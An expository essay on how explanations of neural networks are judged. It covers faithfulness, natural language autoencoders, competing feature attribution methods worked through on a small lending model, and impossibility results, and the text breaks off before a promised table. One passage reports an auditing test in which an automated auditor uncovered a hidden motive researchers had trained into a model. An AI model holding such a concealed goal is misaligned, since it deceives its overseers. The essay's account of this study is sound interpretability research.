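# What makes an explanation of a neural network good, and whether any standard for it is neutral

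## What it means to judge an explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well on a large set of examples, such as labelled photographs or stretches of text with the next word hidden. After that, the weights stay fixed. The network converts each input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, change with each input.

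Nobody designed the rules that a neural network follows, so the people who train it usually do not know how it arrives at an output. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its researchers use many different methods, which can produce incompatible explanations of the same network. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these explanations needs a way to judge which is better.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin". This experiment illustrates most parts of the problem of judging an explanation. The network under study is the target model, and its answer is the behaviour that needs explaining. The explainer is the procedure that generates the explanation,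 in this case an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others. The graph showed that a feature for Texas became active before the answer appeared. Every explanation is expressed in some language, such as arrows between features, a column of numbers or English sentences, and that language limits what the explanation can express.

To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento", as the diagram predicted. A score is a rule that turns such checks into a number, such as the share of predictions that come true.

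An explanation also has to suit the people who use it, and they do not all need the same one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the source of an error, and borrowers whom a lender has refused.

### The main kinds of explanation

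A feature attribution gives each input (a "feature", such as an applicant's income) a number for how much it contributed to the output. A rationale is a simpler variant that picks out the most important inputs without giving them numbers. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposed procedure for using attribution to select those reasons.

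A circuit is a part of the network that a researcher claims carries out a particular computation. A common test of this claim is to switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains.

Other explanations concern the activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to help represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as combinations of a few active features from a large dictionary. It is trained to do this accurately with few features, but not to make the features readable. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they have in common. Researchers score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. The OpenAI researchers who first automated this labelling, for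 neurons in the language model GPT-2, warned that the test cannot distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something merely correlated with it.

The most recent approach does not use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapt two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into an English description *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between *h* and its reconstruction. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8 on fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery.

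### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade its readers and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions, in which plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce the kind of reasons people give, but the classifier may not have used them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers have nonetheless often measured plausibility, either by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked or by asking people for their opinion.

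*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns against confusing a correct argument for a model's answer with a faithful explanation of how the model reached it. If a model detects tumours by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image, a radiologist's account of the tissue could be correct without describing what the model did. The faithful explanation would look absurd because it would cite the mark, but the developer needs that explanation.

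Faithfulness comes in weaker and stronger forms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also agree. The stronger form requires the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the model's over a stated set of inputs. A lookup table and a procedure for long addition can return the same sums, so comparing the sums alone would not show which of them a network contains.

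Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network which generalises well contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to recover. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that success at predicting new cases would be a miracle if the structures inside the network corresponded to nothing. This is a fair reason to expect structure, but a weaker reason to expect that only one description fits it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the opposing view that no single explanation of a network is the correct one.

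Even people who agree to measure only faithfulness have to choose how to measure it. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two measures due to DeYoung and colleagues. Sufficiency measures how far the model's confidence falls when it is given only the inputs that the explanation names, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far confidence falls when those inputs are deleted, so a large fall is good. In an invented example, a lender's model refuses an applicant with probability 0.9 because of a missed payment on card A, a missed payment on card B, and high debt. Given only one or both of the missed payments, the model refuses with probability 0.6. Given only the debt, it refuses with probability 0.3.

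| Explanation offered | Probability with only this input | Fall (sufficiency) | Probability without this input | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment on card A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| High debt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The missed payment scores better on sufficiency and the debt scores better on comprehensiveness, but neither measure is mistaken. The requirement that an explanation "accurately reflects the model" doesn't specify which comparisons matter, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing between such measures is not neutral.

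### Why the weights do not count as an explanation

If an explanation only had to be accurate, it would be enough to write out every step of the network's arithmetic on the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. It is always available, contains no error, and is also a formal proof that the network gives this output. But they do not consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

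In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines, and after training they can inspect every weight and activation, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that such an explanation would need to be compact. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough never to lose. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the compression methods they surveyed could not readily get below about 100,000 numbers, and the compressed networks were no easier to read than the originals.

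An explanation of a network has to be easier to understand than the weights, as well as shorter. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it but harder to read, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on psychology and the social sciences to describe what people want from an explanation. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, and are satisfied with one or two causes. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle" wants to hear that it counted eight legs. Which causes make a good explanation depends on the question and on what the listener already knows, and a standard for explanations has to account for both.

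One might hope that a stricter definition of explanation would exclude the bare weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that studies networks' internal workings, by four conditions on its explanations:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself, and not the larger software system, with its prompts and tools, in which the network runs.
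- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails here.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a law and leaves out the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate harder and move apart.
- Falsifiable: some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

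These conditions define which explanations are mechanistic, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not mean them as a criticism of other work. A complete record of a network's arithmetic appears to meet all four. The definition therefore does not determine which mechanistic explanations are good, a question Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to later work.

### One explanation and the explainer behind it

A score can apply to a single explanation or to the method that generates explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two. The quality *q*, between 0 and 1, belongs to one explanation of one model's output on one input. The quality *Q* of the method is the average of *q* over a whole dataset, so a method with a high *Q* can still give a particular borrower a false reason.

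Much of the evidence for natural language autoencoders concerns the explainer in this sense. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder's descriptions and less than 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that the descriptions as a whole carry useful information, but not that any one sentence is accurate. For example, one description of a rhyming couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation.

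An explainer can also be faulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the then-standard analysis, found signs of social emotion. The equivalent test for a neural network is to run an explainer on one with random weights, which has learned nothing. In one such test, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a randomised language model could judge the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. If an explainer's output describes a mechanism where none exists, there is less reason to trust its explanations of trained networks, although the next one may still happen to be right.

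### Three ways in which quality can depend on the explainer

The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* helps to show where an explainer's influence enters. Every method, on this account, involves a set of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The loss of an explanation *e* is its average error over the questions:

L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(the network's true answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*)

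The explainer then searches, with limited data, for an admissible explanation whose loss is low.

The method used to explain a network may determine what counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes in advance that the network's features are sparsely active and correspond to directions in activation space. If a network stored some quantity along a curve, the autoencoder could represent it only as a collection of separate directions. Comparing explanations of this kind, we would choose the best of them without ever considering the curve.

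The developer of an explanation method may also choose how its explanations are scored. For natural language autoencoders, Anthropic counts a description as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, and trains the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, to score well. Šekrst and Geld object that this rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, which a false sentence can do, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. Experiments partly support them. In an artificial setting where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made the descriptions more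 useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported detail. The reconstruction score therefore carries some information about the model, but a high score does not show that a description is true.

It can help to score an explanation by something outside the method that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which the model planned to end a line of verse on "rabbit", rewrote it to say "mouse", and used the difference between the two reconstructions to shift the model's activation. This succeeded about half the time. Success depended on the model's own output, so agreement between the reconstructor and the verbaliser was not enough to produce it.

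Finally, explainers may differ in how well they find good explanations. Suppose two programs search the same set of circuits under the same test, and one finds a good circuit nine times in ten while the other does so twice in ten. They differ in skill, but the same circuits count as good for both. A neutral standard, meaning a way of ranking explanations that does not build in the assumptions of any one explainer, is compatible with this kind of dependence on the explainer and would let us measure it. But a standard is not neutral if an explainer determines which explanations are considered or how they are scored.

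A standard can depend on the user and still treat all explainers alike. A clinician and a developer may ask different questions of the same network, so the best explanation for one may not be the best for the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that no choice of questions, admissible explanations and error measure is correct independently of a purpose, but that once someone has fixed all three, which explanation does best is a fact about the network and the task. However, a purpose seldom settles all three. Whoever designs the explainer usually makes the remaining choices, and nothing in the framework stops them from choosing in favour of the explainer they prefer.

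A neutral standard would define the quality of an explanation without reference to the algorithm that produced it. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the network's bare weights would always score best, and each further requirement can reintroduce an algorithm's assumptions. The main candidates are agreement with an answer known beforehand, shortness, mathematical proof and success at prediction. Philosophers of science would add broader lists of merits, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework is the version made for this field. Any of these standards might still favour one algorithm or leave conflicting circuits tied for best. Researchers would then have to choose on other grounds, and it matters whether they have a better reason for the choice than habit.

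## Why each attribution method wins by its own measure

Feature attribution methods are useful for studying scores that favour one explainer, because they are simple enough to compare on paper and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean that two explanations rank the features in the same order.

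Even a very small model can produce this disagreement. Suppose a lender uses the same three facts as in the earlier example, but computes an applicant's risk as follows:

*f* = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃

Here x₁ is 1 if the applicant missed a payment on card A and 0 otherwise, x₂ is the same for card B, and x₃ is 1 if the applicant has high debt. The first three terms add up to 1 if the applicant missed either payment, so missing both is no riskier than missing one. An applicant who missed both payments and has high debt, (1, 1, 1), has a risk of 1.3. The baseline is an applicant with none of these problems, (0, 0, 0), whose risk is 0.

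Occlusion, one of the oldest attribution methods, sets one input at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Clearing the missed payment on card A changes nothing because the one on card B remains, and vice versa. Clearing the debt lowers the risk by 0.3, so the attribution is (0, 0, 0.3).

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The method starts from the baseline, adds the applicant's facts one at a time, and averages the increase from each fact over every possible order. Whichever missed payment comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. The attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Debt has gone from the most important feature to the least, although neither calculation contains a mistake.

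### One formula for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such disagreements by showing that eight popular methods do the same kind of thing. Each one fits a simple function *g* to the target model *f* near the input x₀:

*g*\* = argmin over *g* in G of E[ℓ(*f*, *g*, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

The method perturbs the input at random, uses the loss ℓ to measure how badly *g* matches *f* on each perturbed version, and picks the *g* with the lowest average loss. The perturbation ξ is drawn from a distribution Z, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood. G is the set of functions allowed as explanations. For all eight methods, it contains only linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The attribution is the list of weights.

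The methods use either squared error, which compares outputs, or gradient matching, which compares gradients, as their loss. A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input feature changes slightly. The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so gradient matching is lowest when the weights equal the average gradient of *f* over the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad returns this average for noisy copies of the input. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the gradient at the input itself, which is what Vanilla Gradients returns.

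Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the result by the input. Gradients × Input uses only the gradient at the input itself. LIME and KernelSHAP switch off random sets of input features and fit a linear function to the resulting outputs. LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original, while KernelSHAP uses weights that make the fitted coefficients Shapley values. C-LIME also fits a linear function to outputs, but it perturbs the input with noise, as SmoothGrad does.

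The table gives each method's neighbourhood and loss, and the weights it yields for the lender's model. The gradient methods let x₁, x₂ and x₃ also take values between 0 and 1.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | Weights for the lender's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Squared error | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | (0, 0, 0.3) |
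| Vanilla Gradients | x₀ plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| Gradients × Input | x₀ times a random number between *a* and 1, as *a* approaches 1 | Gradient matching | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| Integrated Gradients | x₀ times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
| LIME | x₀ with random inputs set to 0, weighted by closeness to x₀ | Squared error | between (0, 0, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
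| KernelSHAP | x₀ with random inputs set to 0, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
| Occlusion | One random input at a time | Squared error on the fall in output | (0, 0, 0.3) |

LIME's answer depends on how it weights altered versions of the input. Suppose each input set to 0 multiplies a version's weight by *q*, and the linear function may include a constant. Each missed payment then gets *q*/(1 + *q*). If *q* is near 0, only versions very close to the original have much weight, and LIME matches occlusion. If *q* is 1, all versions have equal weight, and LIME matches Shapley. The ranking reverses at *q* = 3/7, and nothing about the lender's model makes a *q* above that value more or less correct than one below it.

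Occlusion matches the formula less closely than the rest. Han and colleagues require a loss that reaches zero only when *g* equals *f* throughout the neighbourhood, but in their proof for occlusion they instead fit *g* to the fall in output when an input is removed. Fitting *g* to the output when only one input is present would give (1, 1, 0.3). Several other well-known methods do not match the formula at all. For example, DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so it cannot be approximating that function.

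### How the score decides the winner

No linear function has a lower average loss than *g*\* in the neighbourhood used to fit it. Each method therefore scores best when its own neighbourhood and loss are used as the measure. The next table gives six scores for each of the two attributions of the lender's model.

| Score | Occlusion (0, 0, 0.3) | Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
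| Gradient mismatch at the input (low is good) | 0 | 0.5 | Occlusion |
| Average gradient mismatch from baseline to input (low is good) | 0.67 | 0.17 | Shapley |
| Fall after deleting the top feature (high is good) | 0.3 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Fall after deleting the top two (high is good) | 0.3 | 1.0 | Shapley |
| Output with only the top feature (high is good) | 0.3 | 1.0 | Shapley |
| Output with only the top two (high is good) | 1.3 | 1.0 | Occlusion |

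The third and fourth rows use the deletion score, which applies comprehensiveness to a ranking. It sets the *k* highest-ranked features to their baseline values and measures how far the output falls. No method can beat occlusion at *k* = 1, because occlusion ranks features by this fall. With the Shapley ranking, the test at *k* = 2 removes both missed payments, and the risk falls by 1.0. With occlusion's ranking, it removes the debt and one missed payment, and the other missed payment keeps the risk high. If the test keeps only the top features, as sufficiency does, both results reverse.

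Han and colleagues found the same dependence in trained models. They used World Health Organization data on life expectancy, with 2,938 records and 20 features, and 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. For each dataset they trained one linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and explained the predictions for 100 random test points. They perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the prediction little if the explanation is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradients × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. Perturbing the highest-ranked features gave results consistent with these.

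These networks had only eight units in each layer. On the credit data they reached 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for logistic regression, so the experiment provides little evidence about strongly non-linear models. But the pattern follows from how the methods work, and there is no obvious reason for it to disappear in larger networks.

### No explanation is accurate everywhere

One might hope to find an explanation that does well under every score. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem against this. They first define the distance between the model and the set of allowed explanations as the largest loss of the best one:

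d(*f*, G) = min over *g* in G of max over x of ℓ(*f*, *g*, x)

The theorem is that if an explanation *g*\* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, then, however small ε is, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(*f*, G). To prove this, we take the straight line from x₀ to the input where *g*\* has its largest loss as the new neighbourhood. The largest loss on this line is then the largest loss of *g*\* anywhere, which cannot be smaller than d(*f*, G), the largest loss of the best available explanation.

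For the lender's model, with inputs between 0 and 1, the linear function with the smallest maximum error is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃. It is off by 0.25 at every corner of the input range, so every linear explanation is off by at least 0.25 somewhere. The function 1 + 0.3x₃ matches the model's output and gradient at (1, 1, 1), but it is off by 1 for an applicant with no missed payments.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where a method does badly may contain only inputs that never occur in practice, so one method could still beat another in every neighbourhood that matters. The theorem does rule out a linear explanation that is accurate everywhere, unless the model is linear.

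Han and colleagues use this exception as their guiding principle for choosing a method. If the target model is simple enough to be its own explanation, the method should return that model. For the model *f* = 2x at x = 3, Vanilla Gradients returns the weight, 2, whereas Gradients × Input returns 6. When they tested a linear regression on the life-expectancy data, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the model's weights, and the methods that multiply or switch off inputs returned the weights times the input. They therefore recommend SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients or C-LIME for continuous inputs, LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for binary inputs, and none of the eight methods for other discrete inputs.

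This principle is a reasonable sanity check, but it doesn't settle the lender's case. The lender's inputs are binary, and both KernelSHAP and Occlusion pass the test for binary inputs. The two methods agree on every linear model, but the lender's model isn't linear, and they disagree on it. The principle also favours one meaning of importance. Someone who wants to know how much an income of 3 contributed to an output of 6 may prefer 6 to 2 as the answer.

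### Axioms and the case for Shapley values

Defenders of Shapley values have an argument that does not depend on any neighbourhood. They list properties that any fair attribution should have and prove that only Shapley values have them all. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = sum over sets S without *j* of [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(S ∪ *j*) − *v*(S)]

where *v*(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present and *s* is the number of features in S. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives the four classical axioms:

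- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.
- Symmetry: features that are interchangeable get equal attributions.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

These axioms determine the answer for the lender's model. By linearity, we can treat the payments part and the debt part separately. In the debt part, the payments are null players and get zero, so by efficiency the debt gets 0.3. In the payments part, debt gets zero and the two payments are interchangeable, so each gets half of the total of 1. Occlusion satisfies every axiom here except efficiency, since its attributions add up to 0.3 instead of 1.3.

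Whether this favours Shapley depends on whether efficiency is desirable. Attributions should add up to the total if they are shares of it, but they need not if each is meant to predict what happens when one feature changes. Requiring them to add up in the second case gives the payment on card A a value of 0.5, even though clearing it alone changes nothing.

Other axioms can single out other rules. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last, then spreads any remainder equally among the active features. The paper proves that, when there are four or more features, this is the only rule that satisfies its five axioms. Two of them, efficiency and the null-player property, are also among Shapley's axioms, but one of the new ones limits how much information a rule may use. As a result, the rule needs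 only about 2*n* runs of the model for *n* features, while exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ.

The two rules agree on the lender's model because they can differ only when three or more features interact. For the model x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ with every input at 1, Shapley values give x₄ a score of 1, and ESENSC gives it 0.875. Each rule is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, but that doesn't mean anyone has to accept those axioms.

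The axioms also don't define what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who missed a payment only on card B, making the baseline (0, 1, 0). The Shapley values are now (0, 0, 0.3), the same as occlusion's, and they still satisfy all four axioms. One can also fill in absent features by averaging over the data, either drawing their values independently of the features that are present or drawing only values that are likely given those features. Sarpong and Commey note that these two definitions agree only when the features are independent. They conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and ask researchers to report the choices behind each attribution.

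### What an attribution can reveal about the model

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; *PNAS*, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask whether a user can work out from an attribution how the model behaves near the input. Their theorems concern methods that are complete (another term for efficient) and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the usual name for Shapley values applied to models, have both properties.

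Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the model's output. Whatever rule the user applies to the attribution, one can ask how often it gives the right answer in the worst case, both for models of the rising kind (its specificity) and for models of the falling kind (its sensitivity). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

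for every such rule. A coin toss that ignores the attribution does equally well.

An example with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 shows why. Completeness requires the attribution to be *f*(1) − *f*(0). One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input. Another's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Both get an attribution of 1, but at the input the first output is rising and the second is falling. The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Common neural networks are flexible enough to represent these models.

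This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common. They prove that, for models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* with random *a*, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time under certain conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions revealed which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

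*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misstates the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that have both properties.

Gradients avoid this problem because they do not depend on a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that gradients can reliably show whether a sufficiently small change to a feature affects the output. But how small the change must be depends on how sharply the model curves, which the gradient does not measure. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to gradients on these grounds. It calls an explanation informative if the models consistent with it are, as a set, less able to fit random labels than the models the user considered possible before.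 By this definition, gradients are not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is not informative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree.

Günther and colleagues also show that explanations can become informative again if the developer guarantees either that the model is simple, for example that its gradient and curvature are small, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Their criterion is demanding, since an explanation could rule out many models and still fail because the remaining set is no less complex. The criterion is also meant for outsiders such as auditors. A developer who can run the model freely needs less information from the explanation.

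Caraker and colleagues prove that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can reflect each model, rank every feature and stay the same across training runs, because one run may rely on the first feature and another on the second. They found this kind of instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. That is sensible advice for someone studying the data, but a lender that used one model to refuse an applicant has to explain that model, and an average over 25 others could misdescribe it.

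### Whether a stated purpose fixes the neighbourhood

Han and colleagues say that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood, and that their formula then gives the best one. A natural reply to the problem of competing scores is that people want explanations for a purpose, and that purpose will determine the neighbourhood.

Sometimes the applicant's question determines which method to use. If they can fix only one thing and want to lower the risk as much as possible, the relevant changes are the ones occlusion makes, and the answer is the debt. If they can fix two things, they should clear both cards, as the Shapley ranking suggests, but that ranking gives the wrong answer when they can fix only one.

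But once the question is this precise, the applicant hardly needs an attribution. The lender can run the model on each possible change and report the results. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and prove a guarantee for it. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, and the user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to δ can change the output by ε. With *n* runs of the model, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least

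1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features.

Many purposes are less precise. An applicant who asks "Should I raise my income?" has not specified by how much. Bilodeau and colleagues varied each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and found similar results with anything from 1 to 50 per cent, so the choice made little difference in that case. "Why was I refused?" is harder. Either missed payment alone was enough to produce most of the risk. It is unclear whether the two should share the responsibility or whether neither counts because the other would have been enough, and knowing that the applicant wants an honest answer does not settle this.

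A purpose would also have to specify the form of the explanation. Each attribution of the lender's model consists of three separate numbers, which cannot express "either missed payment adds 1, and high debt adds 0.3". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. If the two missed payments form one group, occlusion and Shapley values both give 1.0 to the payments and 0.3 to the debt, so they no longer disagree. Vanilla Gradients still gives the payments zero. Choosing this group also requires already knowing how the model combines the two features, which is part of what the attribution was supposed to explain.

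## How a quality score becomes a recipe for producing explanations

Two simple constructions show that explainers of any kind, not just attribution methods, can score best by their own measure.

Suppose a score S gives a number to each explanation *e* of what the target model *f* does with the input x. The score defines an explainer, which goes through the allowed explanations and returns the one with the highest number:

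A(*f*, x) = argmax over *e* of S(*f*, x, *e*)

No other explainer can beat this one on S. We can also start from an explainer A and define a score:

S(*f*, x, *e*) = −(distance between *e* and A(*f*, x))

A's own explanation gets 0, and every other explanation gets less. In the lender example, occlusion gave the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) and Shapley values gave (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The distance between them is 0.71, so each method gets 0 on the score built from it and −0.71 on the score built from the other.

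Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe both constructions and call the relation between them the "definition-evaluation duality". They remark that using an explainer to evaluate itself looks like circular reasoning. The same circularity can be harder to see in a score. The deletion rank correlation is computed by removing each feature on its own, recording how far the output falls, and measuring how closely the explanation's ranking of the features matches the order of these falls. Occlusion returns exactly these falls as its explanation, so it always gets the maximum score of 1. In Zhou and Shah's experiments the next-best method, LIME, got 0.53. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that occlusion was by far the better explainer.

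If two explainers sometimes disagree, then for each there is a score on which it beats the other. Winning on a score is therefore evidence of quality only if there is a reason, independent of the winner, to accept that score.

One reply is that optimising a well-justified score is fine, just as it is fine to train a classifier to make as few errors as possible. Zhou and Shah, for example, argue that if comprehensiveness really measures the quality of an explanation, researchers should search directly for the most comprehensive explanation, instead of inventing another notion of importance and then checking how comprehensive the result is.

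This reply is right, but it raises the standard that the score has to meet. A score might correctly rank the explanations that ordinary methods produce and still rate highly some bad ones that only a search would find. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The comparison with classifiers is also imperfect, because engineers test a classifier on examples whose labels it has not seen, while most scores for explanations use only the target model. The explainer can run that model too, so it can compute its own score in advance and search for the explanation that scores highest.

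### Searching for the best ranking of words

Zhou and Shah tried this with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the most widely used scores for feature attribution. They average each one over every number *l* of top-ranked features, from none to all L of them:

comprehensiveness = average over *l* of [*f*(x) − *f*(x without its top *l* features)]

sufficiency = average over *l* of [*f*(x) − *f*(only the top *l* features of x)]

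They search for the ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The lender's three facts have only six possible orders, so we can score them all by hand. Swapping the two cards changes nothing, which leaves three cases.

| Order of importance | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card, other card, debt | 0.575 | 0.475 | 0.1 |
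| One card, debt, other card | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Debt, one card, other card | 0.475 | 0.575 | −0.1 |

Zhou and Shah give sufficiency and comprehensiveness equal weight, so the search would return the first order, which agrees with the Shapley ranking. But the second order has the best sufficiency, and it would have the best overall score if sufficiency counted more than 7/3 times as much as comprehensiveness. Someone has to make such choices before a search can find the best explanation.

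The words of a 19-word sentence can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, too many to check. Zhou and Shah use beam search, which builds the ranking from the top. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising candidates, tries every remaining word in second place for each, and so on. This works because both scores depend only on the ranking and are sums of terms, so the search can compute part of the total from the top few words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already proposed searching for explanations that optimise these two scores.

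The target model in Zhou and Shah's experiments was a RoBERTa language model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The last column of the table gives the share of words one has to remove, starting with the most important, before the model changes its decision. The search did not optimise this score.

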